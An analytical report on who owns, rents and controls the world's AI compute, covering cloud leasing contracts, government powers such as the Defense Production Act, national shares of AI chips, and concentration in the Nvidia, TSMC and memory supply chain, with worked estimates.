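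Broadcom intends to use the same platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. OpenAI is also installing a chip that it designed and Broadcom supplies. Tan expects both developers to become hyperscalers "in their own right". For now, their capital spending is a poor guide to their scale. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

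SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, now rents computing capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google. Its first agreements with Anthropic, in May 2026, covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month. By October, according to the two companies' filings, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity, and up to $120.5 billion in total by 2029 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026).

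### What a landlord can do

A company's power over the compute it rents out depends mainly on the contract, and SpaceX's contracts give it unusually wide freedom. Either side can end one of two agreements on 90 days' notice from January 2027 and the other from March 2027, so SpaceX could have all the capacity back by the end of May. Elon Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

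Losing SpaceX's computing capacity would hurt Anthropic badly. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so about half of that probably went to SpaceX. SpaceX likely supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's computing capacity, because short-term compute costs more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) warns that the SpaceX capacity could end before its long-term replacements arrive. SpaceX would suffer too, since the same customer provided 34.5% of its revenue.

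Google seems to have given up much more control. It agreed to provide Anthropic with up to a million seventh-generation TPUs, or 2.3 million H100e. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found that the contract has no clause allowing Google to take the chips back, and that this limited Google's own model training. If so, the world's largest owner of AI compute cannot freely direct up to 2.3 million H100e, equal to nearly half its fleet at the end of 2025.

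Long contracts bind the tenant as well. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave its minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. No cancellation terms are public for $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer that breaks its rules. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The unit, like any customer, could look for another supplier, but a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips would find it much harder to switch during a shortage.

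### What a tenant can do

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic, rather than the owners of the hardware it rents, chose to spend less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 on serving customers and most of the rest on research and development. A company that rents compute also holds its own models, and the owner doesn't acquire them by taking back the hardware. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models is an exception, because Microsoft runs the models and OpenAI may be unable to move the chips to other work.

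Renting compute from several providers protects an AI company from any one of them. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it will also set up its own data centers. But some providers have other forms of influence. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

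Whoever controls a tenant ultimately controls its compute. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. An investor who bought shares on the stock market would have very little say over how Anthropic uses its compute.

### What a state can do

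A government with authority over these companies can override their contracts. The main US law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before any others. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. An order to Oracle for data-center capacity could therefore take capacity away from OpenAI, its customer. The Act also protects a company from damages if obeying the order makes it break another contract, which removes a cloud provider's main legal reason to refuse. Congress must renew most of these powers periodically.

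American presidents have used the Defense Production Act for many kinds of goods. In 2020 Donald Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators. Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used it only to collect information. Companies had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about the capacity of 50,000 H100 chips at 8-bit precision. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

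In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and announced that military contractors could do no business with it. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military. Anthropic argued that the law permitted only a much narrower ban, and challenged the decision in court. The threat did not deprive Anthropic of chips, since Amazon and Google signed contracts in April to expand its compute by several gigawatts. But it showed that a government can put pressure on an AI developer through the companies that supply its compute.

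Sanctions can also lead a provider to cut off a customer. In July 2025, after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

China's closest equivalent is the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, which allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilization. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work even when no mobilization has been ordered. Beijing also relies on informal instructions. In September 2025, its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, though this did not affect chips already in use.

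Neither government is publicly known to have used these laws to transfer a private company's AI chips from one user to another. A government that seized only the hardware would still need the developer's models and the staff who know how to run them.

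## Which countries hold the compute

The location of AI chips matters as well as their ownership, because governments have powers over the data centers on their territory. About 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China. All other countries together have about 18%, or 3.6 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, which is less than the roughly 5 million that Google alone owned.

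Researchers have located AI compute by country using customs records, lists of known clusters, and surveys of where cloud companies rent out AI chips. The first two sources give similar shares for the United States but differ by several percentage points for China. The cloud surveys cover many smaller countries and show whose companies and chips each one depends on, but they don't measure capacity.

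### Customs records

Factories in Taiwan make nearly all leading AI chips, so almost every country that holds them, including the United States, has to import them. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer, which estimates national shares from worldwide customs records and data on domestic production. The production data matters most for China, which makes some of its own chips. The 72% and 10% come from this explorer and cover compute added since 2022, but older chips are too slow to change the shares much.

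Customs records are more complete than company announcements because importers have to file declarations. But customs officers classify goods by what they are at the border, so an AI chip inside a server is counted as part of a computer. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, gives the example of a car shipped from Mexico, which is counted as a car whatever parts it contains. The United States reports importing only $40 billion of chips, about 3% of world imports, although AEI calculates that it must import around 15% of world production on net. Most of the difference arrives inside finished products.

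Re-exports cause a second distortion. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* ranks Hong Kong first among importers of processors in the 2023 customs data, ahead of China, Singapore and South Korea, but Hong Kong re-exports much of what it imports.

A made-up shipment shows how the two problems combine. Suppose Taiwan sends $10 billion of AI chips to Mexico, where an assembler builds them into $14 billion of servers for a data center in Texas. Adding up all imports gives $24 billion and credits Mexico with 42% of it. Subtracting Mexico's chip exports doesn't help, because the chips leave as servers and Mexico exports no chips. The two categories have to be taken together:

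Mexico: $10 billion − $14 billion = −$4 billion

United States: $14 billion

Mexico is then correctly counted as holding no compute, and its negative figure is the value of the parts and labor added there. An analyst must still use an average price to convert dollars into compute, so the price uncertainty that affects the world total applies here too.

Subtraction also works only if both countries record the same shipments. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The country whose records are used determines whether the other $3.2 billion of servers are counted in Malaysia or China. At about $29,000 per H100, those servers would hold around 110,000 H100e. That is barely half a percent of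 the world total, so the choice hardly affects the American share, but it could greatly change the estimate for Malaysia. Chips that neither country declares are missing from both sets of records.

The 10% figure for China is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips, at a median of 660,000 H100e, made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. This implies a total of about 2 million H100e, or 10% of the world's 20 million. The agreement only modestly supports the 10% figure, since Epoch AI produced both estimates.

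### Lists of known clusters

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) started from individual sites instead. They searched company announcements, supercomputer rankings and other public sources for single-campus systems that had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they began operating. They listed about 500 from 2019 to early 2025. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the listed systems' total performance and China had 15%. The American systems came to 850,000 H100e, the Chinese ones to 110,000 and those in the European Union to 50,000. The UK, Germany and Japan, which used to be important in supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

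The list covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the true national totals were probably five to ten times higher. The national shares could still be right if the missing systems were spread across countries in the same way as the known ones, but coverage varies widely by company. Pilz and colleagues found about 43% of Meta's H100s, under 5% of Google's and none of Apple's.

With so few systems, a single one can shift the national shares. xAI's Colossus accounted for 2.0 of the 9.1 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second on the American part of the list. The 75% share implies a world total of about 12.1 on the same scale, so without Colossus the American share would have been:

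(9.1 − 2.0) ÷ (12.1 − 2.0) ≈ 70%

China's share would have risen to about 19%.

The choice of unit matters just as much for China. The American systems had 4.8 times the capacity of the Chinese ones measured by 16-bit speed, but 7.7 times measured in H100e. If the countries outside the top three convert at about the same rate as the EU, China's share in H100e is about 10% rather than 15%, which matches the customs estimate. But the lower figure may be an underestimate, because Chinese announcements often omit the type of chip, and a system with no known 8-bit speed is counted only at its 16-bit speed, which is usually half as high.

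Two other calculations put China near 10%. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses 482 existing clusters from the same dataset, gives the United States 77.6% of 16-bit performance and China 10.8%. The market research firm IDC estimated China's total at 7.25 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second at the end of 2024, according to Pilz and colleagues. That equals about 725,000 H100s, or roughly 8% of the world's compute at the time. IDC's figure is the more useful check because it doesn't depend on that dataset.

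A widely repeated claim that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's AI compute appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The index took the figure from the Pilz dataset, so the claim adds no new evidence.

In the list, China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to 15%. Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether the peak was real or came from gaps in their data.

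### Surveys of cloud regions

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford, took a third approach, using cloud companies' public offers instead of customs codes or press releases. Cloud companies divide their business into regions, each a group of data centers in one area, and tell customers which chips they can rent in each. The researchers checked these offers for nine providers that together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions offered AI chips and that these regions were in 33 countries.

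*Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries have chips relevant to training models, "Compute South" countries have chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no public cloud AI compute. Deloitte reports that 24 countries in the newer data had chips suitable for training, though it puts the number with any AI chips at 34 rather than 33.

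These surveys show where customers can rent AI chips, but not how many chips each location has. A region with a few dozen chips counts the same as one with 50,000. The surveys also miss sites that serve a single tenant, such as Abilene, and the data centers Meta uses for itself. If the 31 countries other than the United States and China shared the remaining 3.6 million H100e equally, each would have about 116,000, or a ninth of what Abilene had in November 2026. The real distribution is surely much less even.

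The surveys are better at showing how countries depend on foreign companies for compute. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found that a handful of cloud providers built the AI cloud regions, nearly all of which run on Nvidia chips. A country can therefore have several of these regions even if no domestic company owns or supplies any of them.

### How the United Arab Emirates came second

Country rankings can be badly wrong when they mix existing clusters with planned ones. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, by the American data-center company TRG Datacenters, ranked countries by total AI computing power. The table shows eight of its top ten.

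| Country | H100e in the ranking | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 50% |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 29% |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 9% |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 6% |
| France | 2.4 million | 3% |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.5% |
| China | 400,000 | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 120,000 | 0.2% |

The top ten countries total about 79 million H100e. The figure for the United Arab Emirates alone exceeds both of Epoch AI's estimates for the whole world, which were 15 million in January 2026 and 20 million later.

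TRG's other numbers for the Emirates also rule it out. It credits the country with about 188,000 AI chips:

23.1 million H100e ÷ 188,000 chips ≈ 123 H100e per chip

The fastest chips widely sold in 2025 were each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 188,000 chips would provide at most 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). With 6.4 gigawatts of power, there would be about 3,600 H100e per megawatt, four times as many as Abilene had in March 2026.

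The likely explanation is that TRG counted planned sites. It says it took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's supercomputer dataset, which Pilz and colleagues compiled, and doesn't mention removing any. That dataset includes planned systems, which Pilz and colleagues left out when they calculated national shares, reducing their sample to 470. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would by itself account for most of the 6.4 gigawatts. The high computing power per megawatt would also make sense if the campus will use faster chips that didn't yet exist. TRG doesn't confirm any of this, but it is hard to see how existing sites could produce such numbers.

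Including planned sites distorts the ranking of countries as well as the total, because it favors countries that announce large projects early, such as the Gulf states, over those that publish little. China has 230 clusters in the ranking, more than any other country, but comes seventh with 0.5% of the compute. When Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data, they charted existing capacity through July 2025 separately from planned capacity through 2030. They left China out of the chart of planned capacity because they had too little information about its plans, and treated the figure for its existing capacity as a lower bound.

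### American compute outside the United States

A map of data centers doesn't show which country's companies own them. Across the AI industry, Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) found large differences between where activities take place and which countries' companies are linked to them. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the report's model of the supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam.

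American companies own more of the world's compute than the United States hosts. The five hyperscalers own 71%, CoreWeave 4% and SpaceXAI 3%, for a total of 78%, while 72% of the world's compute is in the United States. Even if these seven companies owned every AI chip in the country, they would still have to own another 6% of the world's compute, about 1.2 million H100e, abroad. The true amount is probably higher, because Tesla, national laboratories and many smaller firms also own chips in the United States. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same period, so the difference is approximate.

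Richardson and colleagues, who found that American companies operated 48% of the foreign projects in their sample by value, put the share at 56% for projects with a reported AI use. To estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could reach through location or nationality, they combined the 48% with an estimate that 54% of capacity was in the United States:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 76%

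The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group and refers to hyperscale data centers of every kind. For AI compute, the customs-based 72% is a better starting point. It also makes sense to leave out China's 10%, because American companies operate little AI compute there. Applying the 56% to the remaining 18% gives:

0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56 ≈ 82%

The second term is a weak estimate because the sample includes planned projects and a quarter of the AI projects' value had no identified operator. But even if American companies operated only a quarter of the compute outside the two countries, the total would still be about 77%.

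Chinese companies operated 5% of the sample by value, and almost none of the part linked to AI. They use more foreign compute than they operate, because they can rent it. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. China's 10% share counts only chips on Chinese territory, so it leaves out the ones used remotely.

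### What governments own

On the list of large systems compiled by Pilz and colleagues, governments and universities owned about 60% of the performance in 2019 and about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80% over the same period, and the rest has mixed ownership. The most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for Colossus.

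The 15% probably overstates what governments own, because they publicize their supercomputers and companies often don't. Suppose the list included every public system in the world, so that everything missing from it belonged to companies. The list covers 10–20% of world capacity, so the public share would be:

15% × 10% = 1.5%

15% × 20% = 3%

Governments and universities owned between 1.5% and 15% of the world's AI compute in early 2025, most likely near the low end. Their share has probably fallen since, because companies bought most of the chips sold in 2025.

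Sovereign AI projects could reverse this decline only if governments own the chips, and in many projects they don't. In South Korea, for example, SK Telecom trained a large language model under a government program on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s that it had bought itself. Overall, Richardson and colleagues found that private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common in their sample of projects. Nearly all the supercomputers were public or mixed, while companies owned most of the ordinary data centers. Companies probably own most of the capacity, since public supercomputers tend to be small. A partition that France added to its national Adastra system in 2024, for instance, has 112 AI chips.

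CNAS tracks 185 government-backed AI projects with data to June 2026, 59% of them for infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed funding. These totals are a poor guide to compute because they mix early announcements with money already spent and cover much more than chips. For example, CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, which has just over 4,000 Blackwell chips. At about $39,000 each, the chips would have cost around $160 million, less than 5% of the budget. TRG's ranking, by contrast, may understate Japan's compute. Japan is one of the two biggest public investors but is not in the top ten, where Germany is tenth with 51,000 H100e.

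Even a government that owns its chips usually depends on American companies. The Abu Dhabi government owns its sovereign cloud, but Oracle operates it. In the CNAS index, 63% of projects disclose a foreign partner, and about half of all projects disclose an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI also sell products under the "sovereignty" label. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products can give a country more control over its data and infrastructure, but often only change how it depends on foreign suppliers.

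State-owned companies make the line between public and private harder to draw. Pilz and colleagues count a company's system as private unless a government provided more than a quarter of the project's funding, in which case they count it as mixed. HUMAIN, a Saudi company under the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, could fall into either category. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that HUMAIN was building eleven data centers of 200 megawatts each. At Abilene's 864 H100e per megawatt, they would hold:

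11 × 200 × 864 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

That is almost as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025. If HUMAIN, a state-owned company, completes the sites and owns the chips in them, it alone could hold more compute than all the government supercomputers on the 2025 list combined.

### How many states hold frontier compute

The number of states with frontier compute depends on how much compute the definition requires and whether a single organization must direct it. The thresholds in the table range from very loose to strict.

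| Threshold | States that meet it |
|---|---|
| Public cloud with any AI chips | 33 or 34 |
| Public cloud with chips suited to training | 24 |
| At least 1 million H100e on its territory at the end of 2025 | 2, and at most 5 |
| A developer using at least 600,000 H100e at the end of 2025 | 1, possibly 2 |

The first two rows measure access to a type of chip. A startup in any of the 24 countries might be able to train a small model locally, but a few thousand suitable chips wouldn't be enough for a frontier model.

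The United States had about 14.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and China had about 2 million. The rest of the world shared about 3.6 million, so at most three other countries could have had a million each, which is about as much compute as the Abilene campus in November 2026.

The EU as a whole probably fell slightly short. Its known clusters had about a seventeenth of the American total in March 2025. At the same ratio, it would have had about 850,000 H100e at the end of the year, spread over 27 countries. One of the larger recent European projects, a site near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, would add only about 35,000 H100e.

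That leaves about 2.7 million H100e for the Gulf states, the UK, Japan, South Korea, India and everyone else. The cluster lists are too incomplete to rank these countries reliably. The Gulf's high position in TRG's table depends on data centers that weren't yet running. So do the figures for South Korea and India, since South Korea's 5.1 million is more than all these countries had together and India's 1.2 million would be a large part of it.

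The last row is closest to the usual meaning of frontier compute, which is enough compute for one organization to train a leading model. The smallest of the five American developers in Epoch AI's dataset, SpaceXAI, used about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025. To match that with chips in China, a Chinese developer would have needed about 30% of the country's compute. That is possible, but the available estimates treat Chinese owners as one group, so they don't show whether any one developer had that much. Renting compute abroad would make it easier to match SpaceXAI.

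Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg found in an August 2026 analysis that developers in the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute. This measure assigns a model to its developer's country rather than to the country where the chips are, so a model that a Chinese company trained on rented chips in Malaysia would count as Chinese.

Any threshold fixed in H100e also becomes easier to meet each year. If the world total reaches 45 million H100e at the end of 2026 and national shares stay the same, countries outside the United States and China will have about 8 million. Up to eight of them could then hold a million each, up from three a year earlier. A threshold of 5% of the world's compute, which was a million H100e at the end of 2025, would rise to 2.25 million, and still at most three of these countries could meet it.

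## How far supply depends on Nvidia and TSMC

Most owners of AI compute depend on Nvidia for chips, and nearly all depend on TSMC to manufacture them. Published figures for Nvidia's share range from about 60% to 86%, mainly because they measure different things. TSMC's share is close to 90% of both AI chips and all advanced processors.

### What Nvidia's share is a share of

Nvidia's chips provided about 13 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 65%. Google's TPUs provided almost 4 million and Amazon's chips 1.1 million, but both companies kept nearly all of these in their own data centers. Leaving them out gives Nvidia's share of the compute that other companies could buy outright:

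13 ÷ (20 − 4 − 1.1) ≈ 87%

This is very close to the widely quoted 86%, although the origin of that figure is unclear. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, credits the figure to a 2021 work in one place and to analysts' recent estimates in another. The newsletter longyield dates it to 2024 and projects that it will fall to around 75% by the end of 2026.

Nvidia's latest accounts allow a rough update. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue for the three months to October 25, 2026. According to Epoch AI, 80–85% of such revenue has come from compute in recent years. At 82%, and at $43,000 per chip, near the middle of Epoch AI's range for the GB300, the calculation is:

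$107.6 billion × 0.82 ÷ $43,000 ≈ 2.05 million chips

2.05 million × 2.5 ≈ 5.1 million H100e

Google's TPU shipments came to about 2 million H100e in roughly the same period. Nvidia therefore accounted for about 72% of the two companies' combined compute, down from 75% a year earlier. Google's shipments grew 2.5-fold over that year, while Nvidia's more than doubled.

The estimate for Nvidia may be too low, because it treats every chip as a Blackwell. Rubin, the next generation, brought in $20 billion that quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If a dollar spent on Rubin bought twice as much compute, Nvidia's share of the two companies' total would be 76%, and Google would have gained no share.

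Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers provided the other 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they also provided 15% of the compute sold in the latest quarter, Nvidia's share of the whole was:

0.72 × 0.85 ≈ 61%

Uncertainty about prices and Rubin widens this to between 59% and 65%. For every 5 points that Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers gained, the figure would fall by another 3 or 4 points.

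| Measure | Nvidia's share | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sold in the latest quarter | about 61% | Is dependence on Nvidia falling? |
| All compute sold since 2022 | 65% | How much existing compute is Nvidia's? |
| Compute from chips sold to outside buyers | about 87% | What can a company without its own chip buy? |
| Spending on Nvidia chips and TPUs, latest quarter | about 90% | Who earns the money? |

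The last row assumes that Google still pays about $12,000 per TPU. Spending is a poor guide to changes in compute because the price of a TPU depends on who buys it. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) estimates Anthropic's first direct order at 400,000 TPUs for about $10 billion in finished racks, or about $25,000 per TPU including the rest of the rack. As such sales grow, Nvidia's share of spending will fall even if its share of compute doesn't.

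### Concentration at each layer of supply

The companies that make AI chips depend on even more specialized suppliers. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on each processor. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

The table compares these layers with chip ownership. The last column shows 10,000 divided by the concentration index, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

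| Layer | Largest firm and its share | Index | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership | Google, 25% | 1,240–1,340 | about 8 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, 65% | about 4,700 | 2.1 |
| Leading-edge manufacture | TSMC, about 90% | about 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

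The index for chip design uses each designer's share of all compute sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia contributes 4,225 points, Google 400 and Amazon 30, and the remaining designers together add at most 90. If the index counted only chips sold to outside buyers, Nvidia alone would contribute about 7,600 points.

The scores for memory, packaging and lithography come from Akimitsu, who used market data from 2025 for the first two. With only three memory makers, the score implies that the two smaller ones, Samsung and Micron, are almost the same size:

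57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

TSMC's share of manufacturing is less certain. Epoch AI points out that the usual estimate of 90% may include older processes than AI chips use, so it uses a range of 85% to 95%. At those shares, TSMC would contribute between 7,225 and 9,025 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. The packaging figure covers only CoWoS, TSMC's own process, and leaves out Intel's competing one.

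The common claim that Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge processors comes from a 2021 source, though it sometimes appears alongside current figures. It counts processors by where they are made, so the percentage can fall as TSMC builds factories abroad, even if TSMC's own share stays the same. ASML's 100% share of the market for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines is also cited from older sources, dated 2021 and 2022, but that figure still holds.

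Every supply layer is well above the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration, while ownership is well below it. Akimitsu finds the same pattern in other data, where cloud infrastructure, the layer closest to chip ownership, scores 1,410.

A high score doesn't mean that a supplier can easily make compute much more expensive. Akimitsu notes that a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up 15% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, and that a B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to produce. If TSMC doubled its packaging price, the chip would cost about $960 more to make, less than 3% of a typical selling price. But the chip can't be made without packaging, so the greater danger is an interruption of supply, which an earthquake, a blockade or a government order could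 cause.

Memory, by contrast, makes up 63% of component cost, or about $4,000 on the same chip. Its price has been rising, and higher costs already seem to be straining Nvidia's finances. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the current quarter, down from about 75%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing.

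### What a custom chip changes

A company that designs its own chip no longer has to pay Nvidia's margin or wait for Nvidia's deliveries. Patel and colleagues estimate that a seventh-generation TPU costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200, though the TPU's peak speed is slightly lower. They estimate that outside customers save up to 30%.

Not every customer can make this switch. Nvidia's software and many free libraries let a small team use its chips efficiently with little extra work. Google's internal tools for TPUs are excellent, but outsiders can't use them. Patel and colleagues think the lack of access matters little to Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler engineers and can write its own low-level code. A university or a young company is more likely to stay with Nvidia.

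Companies that design their own AI chips usually still depend on TSMC. It makes the processors for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, as it does for Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips account for 18.1 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, so TSMC made more than 90% of the world's AI compute, even before counting AMD's chips and the TSMC silicon that Huawei obtained.

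*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta are all adopting TSMC's 3-nanometer process for their main AI chips. In a shortage, Google can get more TPUs only if TSMC gives it wafers that another customer wanted.

Packaging chips outside TSMC partly reduces dependence on the company. TSMC has passed some CoWoS work to contractors such as Amkor, and TPUs and Trainium chips have begun to use Intel's packaging process to differing degrees. But TSMC still makes the processors that go into these chips.

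### How suppliers decide who gets chips

When chips are scarce, acquiring compute depends on a supplier's decisions as well as money. The component in shortest supply has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory. According to Epoch AI, the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's advanced processor output. Most of the rest went into phones and computers, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding the makers of those devices.

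That reserve is running out. Chiam and colleagues expected AI products, including networking chips and ordinary server processors, to use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They describe TSMC as a "kingmaker" that has favored AI customers over makers of consumer electronics. They calculate that switching a quarter of the wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would yield about 1.5 million more seventh-generation TPUs. At 2.3 H100e each, these would provide 3.5 million H100e, nearly as much as all the TPUs sold by the end of 2025. The chips would still need memory and packaging.

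TSMC can't rely only on what its customers say they need. Prickett Morgan (2026) reports in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* that its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said each customer tells the truth, but that their accounts taken together are not true. TSMC therefore also asks its customers' customers about demand. This probably helps chip designers whose buyers have signed long contracts and puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

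Nvidia secures its supplies with very large advance orders. Its commitments for supply and capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, according to Hudson Labs, and then to $390 billion in October. Nvidia's cost of sales shows how large that is:

$115.8 billion × (1 − 0.748) ≈ $29 billion a quarter

$390 billion ÷ $29 billion ≈ 13 quarters

The commitments would cover more than three years of costs at the present rate, but a shorter period if sales keep growing. Some of the money is for data-center infrastructure and manufacturing facilities rather than parts.

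In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argued that this buying effectively denies rivals enough capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. But Google doubled its TPU shipments within one quarter, which shows that Nvidia is far from shutting rivals out. The buying may restrict rivals more in memory, which accounted for most of the increase in commitments. Wccftech's *Hyperscalers Are ‘Scratching Their Heads’ with Rising Memory Costs* reports SemiAnalysis's claim that memory makers favor Nvidia on both capacity and price. Other large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, and even for the ASML machines in them, an offer that a small chip designer can't make.

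Nvidia also influences who can afford its chips. It invests in neoclouds and AI developers, rents back some of the chips it sells, and guarantees other companies' obligations. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* lists up to $105 billion of credit support connected with an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia would rather invest in leading developers than cut prices, because a price cut would lower its margin on every sale. They estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet because it could credibly threaten to buy TPUs.

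Nvidia's investments in neoclouds can also discourage competition. According to Patel and colleagues, CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and other neoclouds that Nvidia has invested in have a strong incentive to avoid rival chips, because they also want early deliveries of Nvidia's newest systems. A neocloud could lose more by giving up those early deliveries than it would gain by hosting TPUs.

Nvidia's support for neoclouds probably makes chip ownership less concentrated. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* describes this support as an attempt to create a "multipolar world". In the October quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Revenue from other data-center customers had grown 195% in a year, which implies that the hyperscalers' share was about 69% in the same quarter of 2025.

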